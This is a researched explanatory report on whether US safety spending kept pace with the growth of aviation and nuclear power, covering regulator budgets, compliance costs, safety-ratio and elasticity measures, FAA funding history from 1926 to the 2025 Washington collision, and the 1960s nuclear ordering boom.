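# Did safety spending keep pace as aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals grew, and what does that suggest for AI?

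## What counts as safety spending, and when does it keep pace?

Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals can each kill many people when something goes wrong, and each grew very quickly for part of the twentieth century. Meanwhile, governments and companies paid people to inspect aircraft, review reactor designs and test drugs before sale. When such an industry grows tenfold, does its safety spending grow tenfold unprompted, or does it stay flat until an accident or a new law pushes it up? The answer matters for planning the oversight of AI and other technologies that are growing now.

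Safety spending means money or staff devoted to preventing, detecting or limiting harm from a technology, whoever pays. One would expect a larger industry to spend more, so total spending is hard to interpret without an activity measure, meaning a measure of the industry's size such as passenger-miles flown, reactors under review or drug sales.

### Four kinds of spending

Safety money comes from several purses, and the quality of the records differs a great deal between them.

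| Kind of spending | Who pays | State of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's budget and staff | Taxpayers, and the industry through fees | Annual and public; US series from 1960 |
| Compliance cost: what companies spend to meet safety rules | Companies, and their customers through prices | Occasional surveys and disputed estimates |
| Voluntary company spending, beyond what rules demand | Companies | Almost nothing |
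| Safety research | Governments and companies | Fair for government programmes, poor for company laboratories |

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate the three industries. Taxpayers pay only part of their cost. The FDA is funded partly by Congress and partly by user fees, which are charges on the regulated industry that pay for part of its regulator's work (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For fiscal year 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the amounts at $3.4 billion from Congress and $3.6 billion from fees. The NRC relies even more on industry. By law it must recover roughly its whole budget from fees, apart from certain excluded activities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). In the NRC's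 *Congressional Budget Justification* for 2026, fees were to cover $819 million of the $971 million requested.

Compliance cost is probably a much larger sum, but nobody has a good figure for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Regulations* points out that this spending never passes through the federal budget, so no official has to add it up. *Regulatory Burden* (1996), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes an attempt to get the figures from companies, which mostly failed. Of 51 companies that GAO identified as having views on regulation, 15 eventually supplied information. None could list every federal rule that applied to it, and none produced cost figures that were both complete and limited to what the rules had caused. Their accounts didn't record these costs separately because the companies had no business use for the figure. One company reached a total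 of $52.4 million by estimating the cost for its largest operating unit and doubling it.

In an earlier study, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen sent auditors into 48 large companies and required each to estimate what it had spent in 1977 beyond what it would have spent anyway. GAO reports that the total was $2.6 billion, against net income of $16.6 billion. The study covered six federal agencies and programmes, but not the regulators of aircraft, reactors or drugs.

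Totals for the whole economy are even less reliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* examined one widely quoted figure, $1.75 trillion. More than 70 percent of it depended on an index of "regulatory quality", and one of the people who built the index said that the estimate misused it. Adding up agencies' own estimates rule by rule probably gives too low a total, and it omits the rules of independent regulatory agencies, as *Methods of Estimating the Total Cost of Federal Regulations* notes. The NRC is one of those agencies. A careful estimate for one rule or one plant is generally more useful than any of these totals.

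Voluntary spending is harder to measure because it is what a company would have spent without regulation. GAO gives the example of a company that spends $1 million a year on worker safety but would have spent $600,000 without any rules. The rules therefore account for $400,000, and the other $600,000 is voluntary. No one observes the $600,000, so it has to be guessed. The guess gets worse as the rules age, since several of the companies told GAO that many regulations had become part of their everyday operations.

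Research spending is better documented where governments pay for it, and it can move in the opposite direction from other safety spending. The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* requests about 2 percent more for safety oversight and certification than in 2026, but 43 percent less for research, engineering and development ($165 million, down from $290 million). In a company laboratory, the safety share is hard even to define, because the same test of an alloy or a compound may help both to develop the product and to protect the people who use it.

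### Why the regulator's budget is the usual measure, and how it misleads

Long-run comparisons tend to use the regulator's budget, partly because it requires no assumption about what a rule costs or achieves. The economist Murray Weidenbaum began collecting American figures in the early 1980s, and George Washington University now maintains the series, which draws directly on federal budget documents. The latest edition, presented in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Highlights of the Regulators' Budget Report 1960-2024* (2026), covers 77 departments and agencies. The center's *Regulators' Budget* lists the FAA, the FDA and the NRC among them. The center calls the figures partial measures and warns that copying them by hand can introduce errors.

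Much of a regulator's budget can go to things other than regulation. In fiscal year 2026, the FAA had regular budgetary resources of $22.6 billion, of which $1.8 billion, or 8 percent, went to safety oversight and certification and $9.0 billion went to air traffic. Air traffic controllers do safety work by keeping aircraft apart, but flights also couldn't leave without them, and for that reason alone their work has to expand with traffic. An analyst who counts controllers as safety spending will probably find that it follows traffic fairly well, but the result may be quite different if the analyst counts only inspectors and certification engineers.

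Reorganisations can also look like spending cuts. The FAA's air traffic line fell by about a tenth between 2025 and 2026, but the same table includes a new Airspace Modernization office with $1.3 billion.

People who are not on the regulator's payroll also do much of its work. The FAA has let manufacturers carry out some certification tasks since the 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The FAA says it lacks the resources to do everything needed "to keep up with an expanding aviation industry", so it delegates to "designees", private individuals or organisations that act on its behalf. In 2004 GAO counted about 13,600 designees, performing 90 percent of certification activities. Hampton (2015), the assistant inspector general who audited the agency, reported that one manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The safety effort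 can therefore grow while the FAA's budget stays flat, but people whose employer has an interest in the outcome may be doing the added work.

Money and staff can also change by different amounts. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests 4.8 percent less money than the agency had in 2018, before adjusting for inflation, and 18.2 percent fewer staff. Spending can also fall for reasons that affect safety differently. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* reports that the agency attributed its lower request for reactor safety partly to faster licensing and oversight and partly to less research. Faster licensing and oversight might not reduce safety at all, but doing less research is a reduction in effort.

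A regulator's budget may be a poor guide to what companies spend. Dudley and Warren, commenting on the federal budget for 2003, argued that each dollar of regulatory spending appeared to impose more than twice the cost on Americans that it had 25 years earlier. Their calculation draws on an economy-wide estimate, so the size of the increase deserves little trust. But if they are right that the cost per dollar rose, a regulator's budget could stay level while compliance costs rose steeply.

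### The safety ratio and elasticity

Let *S* be safety spending in a given year and *A* the activity measure for the same year. The safety ratio is

R = S / A

and it shows how much safety spending stands behind each unit of activity. The elasticity of spending to activity compares their growth:

E = (percentage change in S) / (percentage change in A)

An elasticity of 1 means that spending grew at the same rate as activity, so the ratio stayed constant. When activity is growing, the ratio falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

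Both measures need adjusting for inflation. Nominal dollars are the sums people paid at the time, and constant dollars restate those sums at the prices of one chosen year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline industry quadruples in ten years while prices rise by half.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-miles (A) | 1 billion | 4 billion | +300% |
| Safety budget, nominal dollars | $10 million | $30 million | +200% |
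| Price index | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Safety budget, constant dollars (S) | $10 million | $20 million | +100% |
| Safety ratio (R), constant dollars | 1 cent per mile | 0.5 cent per mile | −50% |

In nominal dollars the elasticity is 200/300, or 0.67, and an official could truthfully say that the safety budget had tripled. In constant dollars the elasticity is 100/300, or 0.33, and spending per passenger-mile has halved. Over long periods economists often use logarithms instead of percentages, which gives ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5 for the constant-dollar figures. The two formulas always agree on whether spending grew faster than activity, but their values can differ widely, so a figure from one isn't comparable with a figure from the other.

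Drug sales are measured in dollars, so inflation affects them as well as safety spending. Correcting both series with the same price index leaves their ratio unchanged but changes the elasticity. Leaving inflation in both pulls the elasticity towards 1, which makes spending seem to have kept pace more closely than it did. Drug prices may also rise faster than prices in general, in which case sales grow without anyone taking more medicine.

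When an industry shrinks, an elasticity below 1 means that the safety ratio has risen, whereas in a growing industry it means the ratio has fallen. For example, if the number of reactors under review halves and the budget falls by a tenth, the elasticity is 0.2 and the safety ratio rises.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* puts spending by all the federal regulators it covers at $533 million in 1960 and a proposed $70.0 billion in 2017. That is a rise of about 130-fold in nominal dollars and 20-fold in constant dollars. Staff numbers grew fivefold, from about 57,000 to 279,000. None of these figures is a good guide to aviation, nuclear power or drugs, because the totals include border security and financial regulation. Febrizio and Warren, in *Regulators' Budget*, break the series down by agency, and the agency figures can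 be compared with a measure of activity.

### Three hypotheses

There are three broad accounts of why safety spending rises, and each predicts a different shape in a yearly series.

Default growth is a rise in safety spending that follows the industry's growth without an accident or a new legal duty. Existing rules can produce it automatically. If a rule requires every aircraft to be inspected, twice as many aircraft require twice as many inspections, and a fee on each application brings in more money when applications increase. Under this hypothesis, the elasticity should be close to 1, the ratio should be roughly flat, and spending should rise as much in years without an accident or a new duty as in other years.

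A reactive increase follows an accident or scandal, either directly or through a law that it prompted. Safety spending should therefore rise in steps. Its ratio to activity falls during a lag, when activity grows faster than safety spending, and then jumps. Total regulatory spending jumped in this way after the attacks of September 2001, rising 23.5 percent in 2002 and another 15 percent in 2003, according to the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Spending Soars*. By comparison, the GW Regulatory Studies Center puts growth over the whole of the 1980s at 24.5 percent after inflation. The jump is unlikely to come in the same year as the accident, because Congress votes budgets in advance. Rules also take years to write, so company costs may rise well after the regulator's.

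An anticipatory increase comes before any major accident, prompted by foreseen danger, test results or political dispute. In this case the ratio should rise early, perhaps while the industry is still small, with an elasticity above 1.

The shapes are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. When activity is rising quickly, a moderate anticipatory increase looks much like default growth, and only hearings, budget requests and similar documents can distinguish them. In aviation, fatal accidents were so frequent for much of its history that almost any increase in spending followed one, so timing alone proves little. A reactive explanation also requires an increase that is unusually large for the series and some evidence that the people who approved the money had the accident in mind.

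More than one hypothesis can hold at once, even within a single year at a single agency. The FAA request for 2027 includes $21.8 million to handle growing demand for certifications and related evaluations, and $17.2 million, mostly driven by growth in launches, to oversee commercial spaceflight. It also includes funds to address the findings of the investigation into the accident at Ronald Reagan National Airport, and $42.1 million for cybersecurity, which is probably preparation for a foreseen risk. Inflation in the cost of contract control towers and telecommunications accounts for another $127.0 million, more than those three sums combined. Different kinds of spending may also follow different patterns. Compliance costs may grow by default under old rules, while the regulator's budget rises only after a disaster.

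### What the ratio leaves out

Much of what is spent on safety never appears as a separate budget line. An aircraft designed to keep flying after losing an engine is safer, and the cost of that design is included in the price of the aircraft. The same goes for a reactor with a thick containment building, or for a drug company's decision to drop a compound that looked toxic in early tests. An industry that moves from inspecting for faults to preventing them through design could have a falling safety ratio while becoming safer.

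The amount of safety work an industry needs may not be proportional to its activity either. Reviewing an aircraft design costs about the same whether the manufacturer builds ten or a thousand, and a research finding about metal fatigue can help every operator. Such work can reasonably grow more slowly than the industry. But congestion can make the need for safety work grow faster than traffic. Ten aircraft sharing an airspace form 45 pairs that could collide, and 100 form 4,950, so a tenfold rise in traffic brings a 110-fold rise in possible conflicts. An elasticity of 1 is therefore a convenient reference point for whether spending kept pace, but judging whether lower spending meant less safety requires accident records.

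## Did aviation safety spending rise with air traffic?

In the United States, funding for aviation oversight and air traffic control has mostly risen in bursts, staying flat or falling between them while traffic kept growing. Some bursts followed crashes, while others followed a war, a strike or a new tax. The best-known burst began before the crash that is usually said to have caused it.

### The early record and what it counts

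Congress first made aviation safety a federal responsibility with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, enforcing traffic rules and running navigation aids. Fatal accidents were routine at the time, but the FAA, in its own history, says the law was passed because aviation's leaders urged it. They thought the aeroplane couldn't reach its commercial potential until the government improved safety standards. *Appropriations for FAA and its Predecessor Agencies* lists $550,000 for fiscal year 1927, its earliest figure, and $10.4 million for 1932.

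In 1931 a crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and the public called for more federal oversight. Appropriations rose a little for 1932, then fell by nearly half over the next three years, during the Depression. Another crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, and appropriations recovered after that year. The crash probably explains only part of the recovery, because in 1936 the department also took over the traffic control centres that a group of airlines had set up.

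These totals cover everything the agency did, not only safety. Wartime building raised the total to a peak of $224.8 million in 1942, nearly nine times the 1940 figure, before it fell to $38.2 million in 1943. From 1946 the agency also made grants for airports, under a law that authorised $500 million over seven years. In the 1960s it paid to develop a supersonic airliner, and at the end of fiscal year 1968 it still held $216.2 million in unspent funds for that project, almost a quarter of that year's appropriation. After 1958 it ran a common system of navigation and traffic control for civil and military aircraft, so some of the later growth probably came from work that the armed services had previously paid for.

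### The 1950s: a rise that began before the collision

After the war, the agency (by then the Civil Aeronautics Administration, or CAA) was still using methods from the 1930s. Controllers located each aircraft from its pilot's radio reports and couldn't place it to within five miles, so they kept aircraft at the same altitude at least ten minutes apart. A technical commission recommended radar and modern radio beacons in 1948, and the Truman administration adopted the plan in 1949. The appropriation for fiscal year 1950 was $187.1 million. Then the Korean War began, and the total fell four years in a row, to $115.9 million in 1954.

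The war doesn't explain all of that fall. In 1953 Robert Murray, an Eisenhower appointee, reported that the government was doing an effective job in air safety. Murray and the commerce secretary then repeatedly cut the CAA's budget and staff (Milner and Garonzik, *FAA's Silver Anniversary*, 1983). By 1955 the agency had as many employees as in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949, which is a long lag in the terms used here.

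It ended abruptly. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so the year 1956 closed on 30 June 1956.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Change | Events within the fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | $115.9m | −15% | No airport grants |
| 1955 | $131.4m | +13% | Collision over Cincinnati, 15 dead (January 1955) |
| 1956 | $197.3m | +50% | Larger airport grants (August 1955); Curtis study (February 1956); Grand Canyon collision, 128 dead (30 June 1956) |
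| 1957 | $278.4m | +41% | Senate hearing on new radars (July 1956); Curtis reports (April and May 1957) |
| 1958 | $406.1m | +46% | Collisions over Las Vegas, 49 dead (April 1958), and Maryland, 12 dead (May 1958) |
| 1959 | $550.0m | +35% | Federal Aviation Act (August 1958) |

The Grand Canyon collision happened on the last day of fiscal year 1956, so it can't have caused the 50 percent rise in that year's funding. Airport grants account for some of the rise. Congress voted none for 1954 and then $22.5 million, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*. In August 1955 it authorized the department to sign grant contracts worth $42.5 million in fiscal year 1956 and $63 million in each of the next three years. It isn't clear whether the totals for the 1950s include this contract authority, though those for 1964 to 1970 do. But subtracting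 the full $42.5 million still leaves $154.8 million for 1956, a third more than in 1954. Spending on the rest of the agency's work had therefore almost certainly begun to rise before the collision.

The cause of the increase is less certain. The Cincinnati collision in January 1955, between a corporate aircraft and a small airliner, came on top of long delays and persuaded the White House that Murray's reassuring report had been wrong. A group of outside experts then reported that the airways were in "a state of acute crisis" and that the risk of mid-air collisions was critical. In February 1956 Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to plan for the traffic that jet airliners would bring. The increase may have been anticipatory, since the worst accident hadn't happened yet, or a reaction to a smaller one. The evidence fits both explanations, and anticipation and reaction probably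 both contributed.

The two airliners that collided over the Grand Canyon were flying in clear weather, away from the busy airways. Their pilots had told controllers that they might detour to show passengers the view. The rules of the time made the pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated and blamed the collision on the pilots' failure to do so, but it also cited inadequate facilities and a lack of controllers.

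In July, within weeks of the collision, CAA officials obtained enough money from the Senate Appropriations Committee to buy 82 long-range radars and expand the network of radio beacons to well over 900. Milner and Garonzik also trace the budget for modernising the airways. Before the collision, the commerce secretary had thought $5 million was ample. The budget more than tripled the year after, then rose to 25 times the original, or about $125 million. If those two years were fiscal 1957 and 1958, modernisation accounts for most of the $128 million increase in the agency's whole appropriation in 1958. The modernisation budget is narrower than the agency's total and a closer measure of safety spending, and it rose much more steeply after the collision than the total did.

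The Federal Aviation Act followed a similar course. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957, and the White House meant to send Congress a bill in January 1959. In the spring of 1958, military jets collided with airliners over Las Vegas and then Maryland. Members of Congress introduced their own bills the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed the Act that August. The accidents sped up by several months a reform the administration had already planned. They explain less of the 1959 funding than the dates suggest, because the fiscal year began before Eisenhower signed the Act and the total probably includes $50 million that Congress voted in August 1958 for a new airport near Washington, now Dulles.

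### The 1960s: six flat years

By 1962 the modernisation was largely funded, and the growth stopped. In 1973 a congressman asked GAO to compare the FAA's growth with that of aviation. GAO's report excludes supersonic development, so its figures are cleaner than those in the appropriations table. From 1962 to 1968, FAA funding rose 7.7% and authorised staff rose 2.1%. Over the same period, aircraft operations (take-offs and landings at airports with FAA traffic control) rose 93.4%, and passenger-miles rose 150.8%.

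The safety ratio and the elasticity follow directly from those four numbers:

| Spending | Activity measure | Safety ratio in 1968 (1962 = 100) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Aircraft operations | 107.7 / 193.4 = 55.7 | 7.7 / 93.4 = 0.08 |
| Funding | Passenger-miles | 107.7 / 250.8 = 42.9 | 7.7 / 150.8 = 0.05 |
| Staff | Aircraft operations | 102.1 / 193.4 = 52.8 | 2.1 / 93.4 = 0.02 |
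| Staff | Passenger-miles | 102.1 / 250.8 = 40.7 | 2.1 / 150.8 = 0.01 |

The FAA had about 1.7 cents for each passenger-mile in 1962 and about 0.7 cents in 1968. Passenger-miles make the decline look steeper than aircraft counts do, because airliners were getting bigger, and a controller's work depends on the number of aircraft rather than passengers. Funding per aircraft operation still fell by 44 percent. These figures are in nominal dollars, and American prices rose by more than 7.7 percent in those six years, so total funding fell in constant dollars.

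GAO's breakdown by type of work shows that the FAA devoted 5,441 staff-years in 1963 and 5,453 in 1968 to flight standards, the part of the agency that inspects airlines and tests pilots. Even for controllers, staff-years grew by only 9 percent over those five years, while aircraft operations grew by 81 percent. Staff-years fell by a tenth for maintaining the traffic control system and by about half for the agency's programme for new facilities and equipment.

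Default growth doesn't describe this period at all, but the choice of starting year makes the 1960s look worse than they were. The FAA entered the decade with new radars bought after 1956, which presumably let each controller handle more aircraft. If the count starts in 1959 instead, the FAA's own figures show that operations at its towers rose by 112 percent between mid-1959 and mid-1969, while the appropriation rose by 64 percent between fiscal years 1959 and 1969, an elasticity of 0.57. That elasticity is probably too high, because the appropriation includes airport grants and the supersonic airliner, but it still suggests that the plateau was partly a pause after a very large rise. Airlines also had fewer accidents per hour flown in 1968 than in 1963, so the falling ratio of spending to traffic doesn't by itself show that flying became more dangerous.

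### The trust fund ties revenue to traffic

The appropriation nearly doubled in two years, from $902 million in 1969 to $1,787 million in 1971. The increase came after traffic had outgrown the system, not in response to any single crash. Delays were costing airlines millions of dollars a year, and controllers had formed a union that complained about congestion and working conditions. In 1970, 3,000 controllers called in sick.

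The lasting change was in where the money came from. In 1957 the Curtis report proposed that airway users pay a larger share of the cost. Eisenhower asked for higher fuel taxes in three successive budgets, and the estimate in the last was that they would raise $108 million a year. The FAA expected to spend $373 million on operations and $140 million on new facilities, so the taxes would have covered about a fifth of the total. Congress didn't act until the Airport and Airway Development Act of May 1970, which raised aviation taxes and put the proceeds into a separate trust fund.

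The fund works much like a user fee, although passengers pay most of it. Under the 2025 rates in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025), a domestic ticket carries a tax of 7.5 percent plus $5.20 for each flight segment. A passenger who pays a $200 fare for one flight therefore adds $20.20 to the fund. If twice as many passengers buy the same ticket, the revenue doubles even without an accident, new law or budget fight to prompt an increase. This is the closest American aviation has come to making its funding grow automatically with traffic.

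However, spending doesn't closely follow revenue, because Congress decides each year how much the FAA may spend. The Congressional Research Service expected the fund to hold more than $17.6 billion in cash in 2025, including $4.8 billion that was uncommitted. The appropriation fell by 8 percent between 1992 and 1996, before adjusting for inflation, even with the ticket taxes in place. Revenue doesn't always follow traffic either. Airlines collected about $7.27 billion in baggage fees in 2024, and applying the ticket tax to those fees would have raised about $545 million for the fund. When the pandemic reduced air travel in 2020, Congress suspended the main taxes and used general revenue to support the industry.

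Oversight also grew less than spending. About a third of the spending increase between 1970 and 1971 was for airport grants. Between 1969 and 1972, staff-years rose by 25 percent for traffic control and 13 percent for flight standards.

### Crashes and a strike, 1977 to 1997

Once the budget had reached billions of dollars, even a major accident had little visible effect on the total. In September 1978 an airliner and a small aircraft collided over San Diego, killing more people than any previous accident in US airspace. Three months later the FAA announced a programme of rules intended to cut the risk of mid-air collisions by 80 percent. The appropriation for fiscal year 1979 grew by 13 percent, but President Carter had signed the department's funding act in August, seven weeks before the crash. The next year it grew by 4 percent, at a time of high inflation.

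The FAA was also short of inspectors because its workload grew after a hiring freeze. Kraus (2023), in *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations*, recounts that the agency's head froze hiring in May 1977. Congress deregulated the airlines in October 1978, and the FAA then had to review hundreds of applications from would-be carriers. The agency's head needed more inspectors, but the president wanted a smaller federal workforce. Deregulation is a useful test of whether safety staffing grows automatically with the workload, because the law itself created the extra work. In this case, it did not.

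The steepest rise of the 1980s followed a strike by about 12,300 air traffic controllers in August 1981. The government dismissed some 11,400 of them, and the disruption convinced many at the FAA that they needed a long-term plan to modernise the system. The agency published one in January 1982, and the appropriation rose by 70 percent between 1982 and 1985.

Two crashes in 1996 had a more visible effect, though only on particular budget lines. After a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida in May, killing 110 people, the FAA announced a seven-fold increase in resources for overseeing hazardous cargo, including 130 new inspectors and legal staff. In July a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off New York, killing all 230 aboard. People at first suspected terrorists, and Congress gave the FAA $144.2 million for explosives detectors for fiscal year 1997. By December investigators were focusing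 more on an accidental fuel tank explosion. Spending after an accident tends to address the cause people first suspect, and in this case that suspicion was probably wrong.

That year Congress added $226.6 million in all for counter-terrorism and safety projects. This was nearly two-thirds of the FAA's increase for 1997 but less than 3 percent of its total appropriation. The total rose by 4 percent, and an analyst who looked only at that figure might conclude that the crashes had made no difference.

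### What airlines and manufacturers had to pay for

These appropriations exclude what companies spent. Much of the best-known cockpit safety equipment is there because a regulator or Congress required it after a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles hit a mountain, killing all 92 aboard. Within weeks the FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. In August 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. The following year Congress required collision-avoidance systems on airliners with more than 30 seats. These systems track nearby aircraft and give pilots instructions to climb or descend.

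Both were retrofits, meaning safety changes required in equipment already built or in use. A retrofit costs more than the device itself because the airline has to take each aircraft out of service, install the equipment, train its crews and maintain the equipment for decades. The dates are firm, but the total cost of compliance is uncertain. Company accounts are little help, as GAO found when it asked for such figures. Regulators' estimates are forecasts made while writing a rule, and usually nobody later checks them against invoices.

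Smaller orders followed other crashes. In October 1994, icing brought down a commuter aircraft in Indiana, killing 68 people. The FAA then restricted that model's flights in icing conditions and required operators to fit better de-icing equipment by the following June. Five months after the TWA explosion, it ordered inspections of fuel-system wiring on older 747s.

Some of the most expensive safety rules may involve no equipment. A Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, and Congress responded the next year with a law on pilots' experience and fatigue. Airlines now generally need first officers with 1,500 hours of flight time, and passenger crews must have at least ten hours of rest between duty periods, two more than before. Regional airlines argue that the 1,500-hour rule contributes to a shortage of pilots, while safety advocates consider it a vital improvement. Such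 rules raise the wage bill every year, but airlines record the added cost as pay, not as safety spending.

Some of the spending came without a crash to prompt it. In the early 2000s the FAA began NextGen, a long programme mainly meant to move navigation and tracking from ground radar to satellites so that the airspace could take more traffic. The FAA had spent more than $14 billion on it by 2022, according to a GAO figure in The Spokesman-Review's *GOP lawmakers seek details of air traffic revamp before giving more funding*. Airlines had to buy matching equipment, including ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts an aircraft's position. Capacity was at least as strong a motive as safety, which may be why the programme was funded without a disaster.

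### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model. The crashes drew attention to the FAA's practice of delegating certification work to manufacturers.

In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to eliminate certification delays but also to oversee the delegation programme more closely. The Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act of 2020 emphasised oversight. It changed the delegation programme, directed the FAA to re-examine how it certifies new versions of old aircraft, and required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards. The FAA issued its final rule on those systems in April 2024, five years after the second crash.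 The cost to companies therefore came long after the accidents, and a data series that covers only the first year or two after an accident could easily miss it.

Congress relaxed one requirement because of its cost. The 2020 law required newly certified aircraft to have modern systems for alerting the crew to faults. The existing 737 MAX models didn't have them, and Boeing and its customers wanted all versions of the aircraft to be alike. In a spending law for fiscal year 2023, Congress exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In exchange, it required two smaller improvements on every 737 MAX, including those already in service.

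Inspectors remain a small part of the FAA. About 8,000 of its 45,000 employees work in aviation safety, including engineers and support staff, while more than 31,000 provide air traffic services. In 1972 the agency devoted roughly 6,600 staff-years to flight standards and medical programmes, the nearest equivalent in GAO's figures. This suggests that the regulatory staff grew by only about a fifth in half a century, though the comparison is rough because the agency has since moved functions between offices.

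### The Washington collision and the $12.52 billion

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines flight and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. In July Congress passed a budget law with $12.52 billion for air traffic control facilities and equipment, available through fiscal year 2029. That was about three and a half times the roughly $3.6 billion Congress had authorised for the FAA's ordinary facilities and equipment account in 2025.

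This increase came after the crash, but the equipment was already failing. In January 2023 an ageing system broke down and halted flights across the country. The FAA then reviewed all 138 of its air traffic control systems and rated 51 of them unsustainable. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) called for urgent action four months before the collision. Equipment can get worse even when its budget holds steady for years. The FAA was already receiving roughly $4 billion a year for modernisation, but its head, Bryan Bedford, later told Congress that most of this went on maintaining old systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*.

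The largest items, $4.75 billion for telecommunications and $3 billion for radar, also point to the older problem. Federal investigators attributed the collision to a helicopter route placed too close to the airport's traffic, and they found weaknesses in how the FAA and the Army managed the risk. New fibre-optic cable would not correct the placement of the route. Officials promoting the overhaul cited the collision along with other mishaps and equipment failures. Most plausibly, the crash influenced when Congress acted and how much money it approved, while the items it funded were replacements that had been deferred for years.

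By 31 October 2026, 21 months after the collision, the FAA had signed commitments for between $4.3 billion and $4.5 billion and had paid out about $1.1 billion, less than 9 percent of the total, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request*. Even so, the agency had already replaced more than 70 percent of its copper telephone network. Because most of the money is paid out well after it is appropriated, dating a safety improvement from the year of the appropriation places it too early.

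The estimated cost has risen as well. In September 2026 GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) found that the FAA had neither a reliable cost estimate nor a single integrated schedule for the overhaul. AVweb's *Bedford* reports that Bedford told a House subcommittee the next day that the first phase would cost $16 billion, and that the FAA's regular equipment budget would cover the difference. Later that month the department asked Congress for $30 billion more. On 13 November ageing equipment disrupted radio and radar, and the FAA stopped flights nationwide for four hours. Four days later the department raised its request to $50.1 billion. Officials tied the new figure to the ground stop, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Traffic Control Request*, although $20 billion of it would go to airport grants and passenger terminals. By early December Congress had not approved the money, and senators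 were still pressing for a full cost estimate.

The remedy that most directly addresses the collision is ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the aircraft around them. American rules require only the transmitter, and aircraft owners would pay for the retrofit. The airliner's existing collision-avoidance system worked properly, but it is designed not to give climb or descend instructions at such low altitude. Investigators calculated that an alert based on ADS-B In could have warned the crew 59 seconds before impact, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026).

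The Senate passed a bill to require the receivers by the end of 2031. It failed by one vote in the House in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing unresolved "budgetary burdens" and security risks (CBS News, *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*). In April the House passed its own version by 396 votes to 10. In November, Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that negotiators had agreed on the requirement for civilian aircraft but not the one for the military, whose helicopter had been flying that night without broadcasting its position.

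## Did reactor safety spending rise with the nuclear building boom?

American utilities bought 72 nuclear reactors between 1965 and 1968. The caseload of the government's reactor regulators rose about sevenfold in the second half of the 1960s, while their staff grew by only half. Nuclear regulation therefore fell further behind its industry than the FAA did behind air traffic in the same years. Spending on reactor safety research rose steeply in the 1970s, and more than half of the increase came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. The main cause of the increase was probably a dispute over whether emergency cooling would work.

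### One agency to promote reactors and regulate them

Until 1954 the US government had a near monopoly on nuclear technology. Congress had created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to keep control of that technology and develop its military uses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to Cold War rivalry. Officials feared losing the lead in civilian reactors to Britain or the Soviet Union, although the country had no urgent need for the electricity.

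The Act told the AEC to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. The same five commissioners therefore decided how much to spend on developing reactors and how much on checking them. In 1955 one of them, Willard Libby, said he worried that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry before it got started. But the AEC and the companies knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry or set it back by years, which gave them a commercial reason to pay for safety before one happened.

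Licensing had two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC granted on "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. When the plant was complete, the utility applied for an operating licence. The AEC could therefore let construction start while safety questions were still open and order design changes later. A panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also examined each application, but the commissioners made the final decision. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, and the AEC granted the permit despite the panel's reservations.

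### Seven times the cases and one and a half times the staff

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to stimulate the market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. By then utilities were buying reactors in large numbers.

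| Year | Reactors sold | Share of all generating capacity ordered that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

The reactors were also getting much larger. Between 1963, when the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant was ordered, and 1969, when it started up, the AEC issued permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Operating experience was still limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less.

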